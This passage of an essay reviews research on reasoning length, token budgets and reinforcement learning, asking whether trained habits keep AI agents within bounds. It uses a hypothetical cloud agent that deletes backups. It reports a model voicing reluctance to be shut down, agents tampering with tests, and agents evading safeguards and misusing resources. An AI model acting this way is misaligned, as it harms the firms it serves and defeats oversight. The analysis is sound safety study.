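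The ceiling is fairly low, so some of these runs might have finished with a higher one, but results from another small model suggest that few would have been correct. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, found that Nemotron-4B's responses to hard problems fell into two groups. Those shorter than 2,000 tokens were correct 88% of the time, and those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens only 0.6%.

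Spotting early which runs won't finish would be useful. Oladri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity 150 tokens into a run to predict whether the run would finish. Given one run that would finish and one that wouldn't, the best version correctly identified which was which about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Oladri and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Pipis and colleagues, which found that distilled models get stuck in loops substantially more often than their teacher models. One possible reason is that the student learns to imitate the wording of its teacher's checks without gaining the ability that makes those checks succeed. This counts against the sceptic's third premise, which relies on learned habits to keep reasoning within bounds, because a model can copy a habit in a form that no longer works.

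All these models have between 4 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models to which firms usually give login credentials. The results show that training a model to reason at length doesn't guarantee that it will stop, but they are poor evidence that the largest models fail in the same way. In every case, a hard cap was enough to end the run.

### Thinking past the answer

Models that do stop reasoning often stop late. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that in five open reasoning models, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. Easy problems can need very little reasoning. With only 256 thinking tokens, the model that struggled with the AIME got at least 95% of its usual score on primary-school arithmetic.

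Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured how accuracy changes as a model reasons. They recorded a model's reasoning, cut it off at successive points, and had the model answer 16 times from each point. Across six open models and four sets of problems, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the point where accuracy peaked, and accuracy ended 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

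The extra thinking reduced accuracy more in some subjects than in others. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 79% of the tokens came after accuracy peaked, but accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On graduate-level science questions, 61% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

These figures probably overstate the waste. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to exceed the true peak, so part of the 9-point drop may be a statistical artefact. The peak can also be identified only in hindsight. A check that leaves the answer unchanged may still have been worth making, because its value depends on how likely it was to change the answer.

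Guan and colleagues found that most later steps did not change accuracy. Among those that did, decreases became more common relative to increases, and in some later stretches decreases outnumbered increases. An ideal agent never does worse by thinking longer if thinking uses no resources, but these models sometimes did, and in those cases extra time moved them away from the ideal.

Software outside the model can remove some of the excess reasoning. Min and colleagues built a system that compares each reasoning step with the previous one. When a step seems to repeat old ground, the system prompts the model for a trial answer. It ends the reasoning if the model is confident and gives the same answer the next time a step seems repetitive. This cut token use by 26.2% on average with no loss of accuracy. A cruder rule, which stops as soon as successive trial answers agree, cut one model's token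 use by 82% but stopped too soon, lowering its accuracy from 58% to 35%.

Developers can also train models to judge better when to stop. Lee and colleagues noticed that a model often states the right answer, reconsiders it, and ends with a wrong one. For example, it might correctly answer 12 and then change its answer to 15. Ordinary reinforcement learning penalises every token of that response. Their method, DASH, splits the response wherever the model commits to an answer. It rewards the stretch that led to 12 and penalises the stretch that led to 15, with a larger penalty the longer that stretch is. Adding DASH to one standard training method raised Nemotron-4B's average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 58.1% to 59.5%, and the model abandoned its approach 41% less often. Its responses stayed almost exactly the same length, so the training improved how the model used its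 tokens without saving any.

JetBrains targeted unwanted reasoning more directly in a version of Mellum 2 that is supposed to answer without thinking aloud. During training, the model began to fill its answers with words such as "wait" and "actually", so the engineers reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many of these words. Near the end of training, the average mathematics response contained 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The engineers also lowered the reward for any response close to the maximum length.

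None of this training involves ethical values. The developers penalised wasted text, and the model learned habits that suit the penalty, much as Russell and Subramanian's designer chooses a program in advance. These results favour the sceptic on the narrow question of length.

### Estimating what a task will cost

An agent deciding whether to continue needs some idea of how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B could estimate this. They recorded each model doing a task with no budget, then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, research questions that need several searches, repairs to real software, and a simulated warehouse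 with a budget of money, weeks and storage space.

A range scores well if it is narrow and contains the true figure. If the model used 1,000 more tokens, a guess of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, because it contains the true figure but is 400 tokens wide. A guess of 500 to 900 scores 0 because it doesn't contain the true figure.

The models' estimates were poor. The best ranges, Gemini's on the warehouse task, contained the true figure about half the time, and Qwen3's on the research questions never did. In all 20 combinations of model and task, wrong guesses were more often too low than too high. The models were also slow to recognise failure. After using 60% of the budget on runs that eventually failed, they still said success was possible more than 70% of the time.

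Being good at a task didn't guarantee being good at predicting the budget it would need. Lin and colleagues put the correlation between success and budget awareness at about 0.35, so one accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in the other. They apply this figure to the accuracy of the models' predicted ranges in one place and to judgements of whether a task is possible in another. With about 20 data points, it is also hard to distinguish from no correlation. Individual cases are a safer guide. On the research questions, for example, Opus completed the most tasks, but Sonnet's ranges contained the true figure more often, 37% of the time compared with 23%.

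An agent that stops when further effort no longer seems worthwhile can continue too long if it underestimates the remaining work. But when the models did warn that a task was impossible, the warnings were informative. Ending each run at that point would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training improved yes-or-no judgements more than estimates of amounts. A small Qwen model correctly judged whether it could finish the box puzzle 25.5% of the time at first and about 90% after studying examples. The share of its estimated ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5% to 47% after it also received reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning alone, the model either called everything impossible or replied in an invalid format. Three models trained on one task and tested on another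 kept only 17% to 36% of the score they had reached.

Of these tests, the warehouse most resembles the firm's 200 rented machines, because its budget covers the cost of the agent's actions but not of its thinking. For money, projecting from the spending so far was often as accurate as asking the model. A firm that wants to limit its cloud bill may therefore lose little by relying on ordinary accounting software.

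### Sharing one budget among several problems

The cloud agent also has to divide its two million tokens among servers, storage and the other items on the bill. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of division by giving models six problems at once and a single budget for all of them. Each set contained three easy problems, two medium and one hard, from mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used on such sets when it had no limit.

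The researchers had also run each problem alone at several budgets, and they used those results to calculate which division of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers. Suppose a model needs 1,000 tokens for problem A, 3,000 for B and 9,000 for C, and has 5,000 to share. It does best by skipping C and solving A and B, but if it starts with C, it may solve nothing.

The results below are for programming problems, with tools available, and count correct answers out of six.

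| Model | 20% budget: actual | 20% budget: best division | 80% budget: actual | 80% budget: best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

Across six models and every condition, the best division of the budget beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. But the best division was calculated with hindsight, so nobody choosing in advance could match it. A comparison with splitting the budget into six equal parts looks fairer, but it also favors the alternative, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within a sixth of the budget. At the 80% budget without tools, the equal split beat three of the six models according to the paper's abstract and four according to its detailed results.

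The effect of order is more convincing. Wang and colleagues shuffled the problems, so a problem's position was unrelated to its difficulty. When the models worked without tools, all six were less accurate on the last problem than on the first, at both budgets. They seem to have used their tokens on whatever came first. An agent with the same tendency, working through a cloud bill overnight, might spend most of the night on the first line.

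The models also gave up too soon. With tools and a tight budget, the most common reason four of the six models missed a solvable problem was that they had spent the budget on other problems. With the looser budget, the most common reason for four models was that they stopped after partial progress on problems they had solved when working alone. This accounted for 67% of DeepSeek's misses and 55% of GPT-5.5's. So a model that decides for itself when to stop can stop too late or too early, and training that rewards only brevity could make early stopping worse.

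A fixed rule helped in some cases. The researchers made three of the models look at every problem before working longer on any one of them. DeepSeek's programming score at the tight budget rose from 2.60 to 4.10, but Hy-3's abstract reasoning score fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule works for programming because running the code shows which problems are worth more effort, while in the other subjects a quick look uses tokens and reveals little.

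### When the end of the run changes the choice

A budget can also change which option an agent prefers. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows this mathematically for an agent whose budget rises with its gains and falls with its losses, and whose run ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent can't lose more than it has left, so any further loss falls on the person it works for.

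They give the example of an assistant whose budget is the user's patience. It has three possible replies.

| Reply | Possible results | Average value | Average value to an agent with a budget of 10 and one reply left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Give a very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

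The moderate answer would serve the user best. But the agent can lose only 10, so a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20, and it prefers the reply whose worst possible result is most harmful. An agent with many replies still to come can instead have reason to be too cautious, because it would lose everything it could have gained later if the replies ended early.

This prediction is about agents that maximise utility, which language models may not do. It also applies better to a limit on losses than to a plain token cap, since a bad decision doesn't use up tokens. But the cloud agent's position is similar in that its run is over by morning, while any harm from deleting the backups comes later and falls on the firm. If the agent's utility counts only what happens before the run ends, a cap on length gives it no reason to avoid that harm.

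### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Amodei's argument that some models will become dangerous assumes that some of their strange behaviours will be coherent and persistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how coherent models' mistakes are. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

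Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. Error-incoherence, the measure used in these experiments, is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each answer four times.

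| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The model in the last row has half the error of the model in the first row but counts as less coherent. Incoherence is a share of the error, so a model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time.

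The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. They used science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For multiple-choice questions, they applied a probability-based version of the split. Incoherence rose as reasoning got longer in every setting. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were clearly less consistent.

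That comparison still doesn't show that length causes inconsistency, because a confused model may both write more and answer erratically. When the researchers changed the length directly by giving models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The fall was much smaller than the difference in incoherence between naturally long and short attempts. Plausibly, unplanned length is mostly a sign that a model is struggling, while a larger budget gives it some room to correct itself.

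Averaging several attempts also reduces variance. The average of four independent answers has a quarter of the variance of one, and tests with o4-mini followed this pattern. An agent that acts on the world can rarely do this, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged.

Greater capability didn't reliably make models more coherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend is noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

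Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are evidence against the idea that a model comes closer to the ideal agent just by thinking longer. But the researchers measured whether a model repeats its answers to questions with a known target, which differs from measuring whether an agent keeps to a goal over weeks of work.

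### Distraction and self-preservation

Longer reasoning can also push answers in a consistent direction. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they think more. They asked models for more or less thinking, and separately ranked five attempts at each question, made without instructions about length, from shortest to longest. Longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests, so they designed their own tasks.

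In one question, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange and must say how many fruits it has, but the text also includes irrelevant probabilities or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned longer about questions with irrelevant probabilities. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest attempts and 30% of its longest. Another question resembles a well-known puzzle about shared birthdays, but it only asks how many rooms there are, and the text mentions one room. Models often recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution.

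In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were by far the best predictor. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to hours of study and more to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing it a few examples of real students' habits and grades largely corrected this.

These are failures to judge what is relevant. Unlike Dennett's R2D1, the language models did not run out of time, but the longer they reasoned, the more the irrelevant material affected their answers. A tight cap would have improved their accuracy on the fruit question, a rare case where limiting the length of reasoning also improves which information a model considers.

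Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of questions about behaviour that matters for safety. One set was about how a model feels about its developers switching it off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning, but in 47% with the most reasoning. It tended to deny having any wish to continue in its short answers, but in its long ones it often wrote of a reluctance to stop, while doubting whether the feeling was real. The rate of acceptance rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek-R1.

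The researchers focused on this set because it showed a clear pattern, while most of the others showed flat or noisy trends. With 15 sets and several models, a few trends could appear by chance. The test also records what a model says about itself, and a model that says it is reluctant to stop may never act to avoid stopping. But if the effect is real, a safety test that allows only short answers could miss it.

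The scattered errors found in one paper and the consistent shift found in the other can occur together. Suppose Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off with the same probability on every question. Score acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0, and take 1 as the target. At 60% acceptance, bias² is 0.16 and variance is 0.24, so incoherence is 0.6. At 47%, bias² is 0.28 and variance is 0.25, so incoherence is 0.47. On that assumption, longer thinking would have made the unwanted answer both more common and more consistent. Real questions differ, however, and Hägele and colleagues show an example in which Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently almost every time. Its answers could therefore lean further towards self-preservation while still varying widely. The two papers share several researchers and models, so they are not fully independent evidence.

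### Inconsistent agents can still do harm

For long schemes, scattered errors are probably safer than a consistent wrong goal, because a plan that needs 50 steps in the same direction will usually fail if the agent changes course every few steps. But an agent that makes scattered errors can still do harm that takes only one step, such as deleting the backups.

Suppose the cloud agent deletes the backups in one run out of 20, for no stable reason, which makes its behaviour very inconsistent. If the firm runs it every night, the chance that the backups survive 30 nights is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21%, and harmless runs don't restore them once they are deleted. Inconsistency also makes the problem harder to catch. An agent that always deleted the backups would do so in its first test, but this one would get through five test runs without an incident 77% of the time.

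The measure of incoherence also depends on what counts as an error. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which the training goal and the intended goal were nearly the same. They warn that where the two goals differ, errors caused by that difference would come to dominate as models become more capable, because more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. The firm's instruction to cut the bill differs from what the firm intends because it doesn't mention the backups, and a more consistent agent might delete them more often.

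## Whether training limits what a model will consider

The cloud agent's training partly determines how often it deletes the backups, by making that option more or less likely. Of the sceptic's bounds, only learned habits could limit the scope of what a model considers, so whether the bounds are enough depends largely on how firm those habits are and how later training affects them.

### How training sets the odds

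Training a model to imitate human text makes some continuations likely and others extremely unlikely. People who write about cutting a storage bill often suggest compressing files and hardly ever suggest selling the building, and a model trained on their writing has similar odds of suggesting each. But *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) points out that the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token, and therefore every finite text, some chance of appearing. Many systems exclude some texts by dropping the least likely tokens at each step, but the model can often express the same idea in other words.

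Reinforcement learning then shifts the odds. In the kind that most of this research examines, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Wu and colleagues write the objective as the expected reward minus an optional penalty for departing from the base model, which is the model before this training. If the base model gives a response *y* the probability *q*(*y*), and *R*(*y*) is the reward, the ideal result of training is

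π(*y*) = *q*(*y*) *e*<sup>β*R*(*y*)</sup> / *Z*,

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose developers train an agent with a reward of 1 for reaching a savings target and 0 for missing it. If β is 10, reaching the target multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000.

| What the agent does | Before training | After, if ordinary savings can reach the target | After, if they can't |
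|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the target | 99.89% | 4% | 31% |
| Reaches it with ordinary savings | 0.1% | 87% | Impossible |
| Reaches it by deleting the backups | 0.01% | 9% | 69% |

This reward doesn't depend on how the target is reached, so training makes both deletion and ordinary savings far more common, with deletion still a tenth as likely. When ordinary savings can't reach the target, training reinforces only deletion. If the checking program counted deletion as a failure, the probability of deletion would stay at 1 in 10,000 or fall.

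Real training is less thorough than the formula, because reward can reinforce an option only after the model tries it. With eight attempts per task, an option with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per attempt turns up in about one task in 1,250. The habits learned from human text therefore give some protection by keeping bad options out of the training sample.

### Success over many attempts

Researchers measure the range of problems a model can solve using pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

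Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 15.5% to 45%, while the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from about 96% to 50%.

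In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 primary-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning selects among lines of reasoning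 the base model already had, whereas distillation from a stronger model adds new ones.

The pass@*k* formula also applies to forbidden options, because taking one even once is enough to cause harm. For example, the agent that deleted the backups did so in one run out of 20.

### Sharpening or new ability

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had too little training. NVIDIA's ProRL method runs reinforcement learning for much longer and takes steps to keep the model exploring. Its developers argued that this can substantially extend reasoning in areas where the base model is weak.

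Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, in which linked points must have different colours, one ProRL model was right 96% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 12% for its base model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle. Across 3,404 questions of many kinds, a later version solved 48 that the base model never solved, and the base model solved 175 that the later version never did. Some of these failures are due to chance, because a model with a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each attempt will still fail all of 8,192 attempts 37% of the time. But chance should add about equally to both counts, so most of the difference between them is probably real.

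In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but put a larger number of other problems out of reach. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Training usually involves eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the success rate is probably about 1 in 8, and at that rate the chance of failing all 256 attempts is about 10<sup>−15</sup>. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it further concentrates the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often. They therefore built a method that puts most of the training into problems with no successes yet.

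| Training | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Standard method (GRPO) | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Weighted towards unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the rise from 53.3% to 63.3% amounts to three problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) plausibly attributes the losses under standard training to problems the base model rarely solves, where training can reinforce a wrong approach before the model has produced a right one. At a success rate of 1%, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time.

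GRPO scores each attempt at a problem against the average of its group, so if all the attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, showed the model 20 worked solutions from a teacher before each of three rounds of training. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Since a teacher supplied the missing ideas, the result doesn't show that reward alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

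*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how reinforcement learning might extend what a model can do. The chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail in all of 256 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13 attempts and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256. A base model may therefore be capable of every step but unable, in practice, to complete the whole solution. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, reconciles the conflicting results in a similar way, concluding that reinforcement learning can extend what a model does if earlier training has supplied the basic skills.

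That seems the most likely resolution, although most of the experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and problems with known answers. It supports the sceptic's view less than the original finding seemed to. Training can confine a model to familiar steps and still let it combine them into unfamiliar plans. Where training narrows what a model considers, it keeps whatever earned reward, which may not be what people would accept.

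### Results beyond the human record

Research mathematics shows how far such combinations can go. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, and roughly one in eleven yielded a result, at an average of about three hours of intensive computing each. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had versions that a computer could check.

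OpenAI's main results, as described in *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi, include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove it. Another result lowers the number of steps for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices to about *n*<sup>2.25</sup>, from a previous best of about *n*<sup>2.37</sup>. On 26 October OpenAI followed these with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the limits of fast algorithms. Experts had long assumed the hypothesis was true, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, so learning from people who believe something evidently doesn't stop a model from refuting it.

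These results refute any claim that learned habits confine a model to conclusions people have already reached. They don't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because OpenAI has not released the model, so outside researchers can't sample its base version thousands of times to see whether it could already produce the proofs. Even a base model may be able to go well beyond what people have worked out, by combining familiar steps in new ways. Every step in a computer-checked proof follows an accepted rule of logic, and only the arrangement is new. Similarly, an agent without permission to delete backups could get them deleted by shortening their retention period, using a command that administrators type every day.

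The prompt also included an instruction to solve the problem even if it was "open". People usually take that word as a reason to work on something else, and a model could easily learn the same habit from them. If this model had, one sentence of instruction was apparently enough to overcome it, though measuring the sentence's effect would require a comparison without it.

### From checkable problems to open-ended ones

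Mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded. But the program checks only the statement it is given. According to the Hindustan Times article, a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen examined OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and found that the computer-checked proof differs from the one in the written paper. Hansen thinks the checked version does solve the problem, so the mismatch is probably harmless, but a reader who took the check as verification of the written proof would have been mistaken. A critical blog post, *Slopocalypse*, objects that solved problems are only a proxy for the new understanding mathematicians want.

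Agents show a similar divide. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress is easy to verify. The agents did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. We therefore can't infer from the mathematics that the cloud agent could outwit the firm with equal ingenuity.

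The firm's task has a checkable part and an open-ended part. A program can check the total on a bill as easily as the answer to an equation, so searching for ways to lower the bill is like searching for a proof. But a program can't tell from the total whether the firm would accept a particular way of lowering it, which is a matter of judgement. Training that rewards only the checkable part could make an agent much better at finding ways to lower the bill without making it any better at judging whether they are acceptable.

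### Is trained restraint a value?

Some training does address the judgement. People who write about backups also write about the day they needed them, and developers add human opinion more directly by asking raters to compare pairs of responses. A second model learns scores that predict the raters' choices. In the usual formula, a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>),

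so a response that scores 2 points more than its rival wins about 88% of the time. The developers then train the main model to produce high-scoring responses. If the raters dislike reckless deletion, their dislike becomes a number that makes deletion less likely. A defender of values can reasonably say that such a limit is made of human values, and that the sceptic has renamed them "habits".

The sceptic answers that a disposition is not a value. A dog can learn to stay out of the kitchen without caring about hygiene. Similarly, a model might avoid deleting a firm's backups because such deletions scored badly in training, without valuing the firm's records. On this view the values belong to the raters, just as the utility function in Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter belonged to its designer.

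But Seidman's account of caring also involves a disposition to leave certain options out of deliberation. His job hunter's disposition extends further than the dog's. If the public relations firm offered him the same work under another job title, he would presumably turn that down too, because he is responding to what the work would do to Tibetan culture. This suggests judging a model's restraint more by whether it holds in unfamiliar situations, and when breaking it would bring success, than by what the model is like inside.

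The firm could run such a test on copies of its systems. It could let the agent shorten the retention period, which would destroy the backups without a delete command, and separately let it delete a test machine's unneeded backups. An agent that responds to the harm should refuse the first option and accept the second. One that has learned only to avoid the words "delete" and "backup" would do the opposite. The firm could then raise the savings target from 20%, which ordinary measures can reach, to 30%, which they can't.

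People sometimes fail tests of that last kind. When Seidman's deliberator finds no solution inside her boundaries, she considers crossing the one she cares about least. An agent that gives way under pressure may therefore have had something like a weak value, but the firm loses its backups whether or not the agent had one.

### Restraint when success is hard

Rewarding only results tends to weaken restraint most on the hardest tasks. GRPO gives each attempt a score equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task that it can't complete without cheating. Seven times it stops and reports failure, and once it tampers with the test and passes. The tampering scores +2.65, and each honest report scores −0.38. If half the attempts had passed, each success would have scored only +1. Training therefore reinforces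 a success more strongly when successes are rare, however the agent achieved it, and an honest report of failure earns no more than a botched attempt. Once developers notice the problem, they can correct it by catching the tampering or by rewarding accurate reports of failure.

METR's findings fit this arithmetic. In early 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. This included getting around safeguards and using resources they weren't supposed to use. METR drew its examples from company reports and its own tests, so they don't give a rate for ordinary work and can't show that rewarding results was the cause. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term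 power. The agents failed to show restraint in how they completed assigned tasks, and the firm's backups depend on that same restraint.

The evidence on unfamiliar situations is less direct because it concerns skills rather than restraint. Hu and colleagues report that training on worked examples teaches new patterns of reasoning but lowers performance on problems unlike the examples, and that later reinforcement learning recovers only part of the loss. In controlled tasks, models that first learned separate basic skills later handled new kinds of problem, while models that learned from complete solutions generalised poorly. If restraint follows the same pattern, showing a model many examples of agents refusing to delete backups would do little to stop it from shortening a retention period. Teaching it to work out what an action destroys and who depends on it would probably do more.

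## What records of deployed agents show

A cap can keep an agent within bounds only if somebody has set it and it works. Many firms now use agents for paid work, and users often complain publicly about unexpected bills. Those complaints and a few better-known incidents are the main evidence on how well limits work outside the laboratory.

### A catalogue of surprise bills

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents ran up unexpected costs. The cases involve 21 frameworks, the software kits developers use to build scaffolds. Khan started from popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, and kept those that offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway costs. Khan then searched their fault reports for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and found 167 candidates. Khan retained the 110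 that gave a figure for the loss, described how it happened, or included an admission from the project's maintainers that the problem was general. These consist of the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a missing budget feature, and 5 borderline cases.

Most of the losses were small. The largest, about $2,150, makes up more than half of the catalogue's total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of a loop in the step that compacts long records.

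Two people independently sorted the entries into fixed faults, unfixed faults, maintainers' comments and feature requests. They agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%. Guessing in the same proportions would have produced agreement about 35% of the time, so Khan reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.84.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. But this test didn't check the separate division of the entries that produced the figure of 63, so the exact number is less certain than it looks. The catalogue still leaves little doubt that such overruns keep happening.

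The raters agreed much less about causes (kappa = 0.44), so the counts below are only a rough guide. They cover all 110 entries, including those with no reported loss.

| Main cause | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps retrying a failed step | 27 | 12 |
| Users can't see costs properly | 22 | 9 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 | 7 |
| Stored data multiplies | 13 | 5 |
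| The framework has no overall budget | 12 | 6 |
| Sub-agents multiply the spending | 11 | 6 |
| The software silently drops settings meant for the model's provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media inflate costs | 6 | 2 |

The catalogue doesn't show how often agents overspend. Khan chose projects partly because users had complained about costs, and nobody counted the runs that went as planned, so the 63 incidents could have come from ten thousand runs or ten billion. The catalogue also doesn't include products with private fault reports, such as the coding tool Cursor.

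To check whether the choice of projects had created the pattern, Khan selected another 20 by popularity, without first searching for cost problems. A single rater read 186 of their fault reports and found qualifying cases in 12 projects. This suggests that the problem is widespread among projects, but the count doesn't show how often overruns occurred in each one. The catalogue's entries also rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but Khan draws no conclusion from this because the use of agents grew over the same period.

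### Three sub-agents and one counter

In one of the most common designs, an agent divides a task among sub-agents that share one budget. Khan reproduced a fault that this design makes likely. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 thousandths of a cent, and each had to make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 at a cost of 23 thousandths, or 69 in total. Each sub-agent checked the balance before its call and recorded the cost afterwards.

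All three sub-agents checked the budget before any call had finished, so each found the full 60 still available. Together they spent 69. The group overspent in all 30 runs, although each sub-agent had followed the rule.

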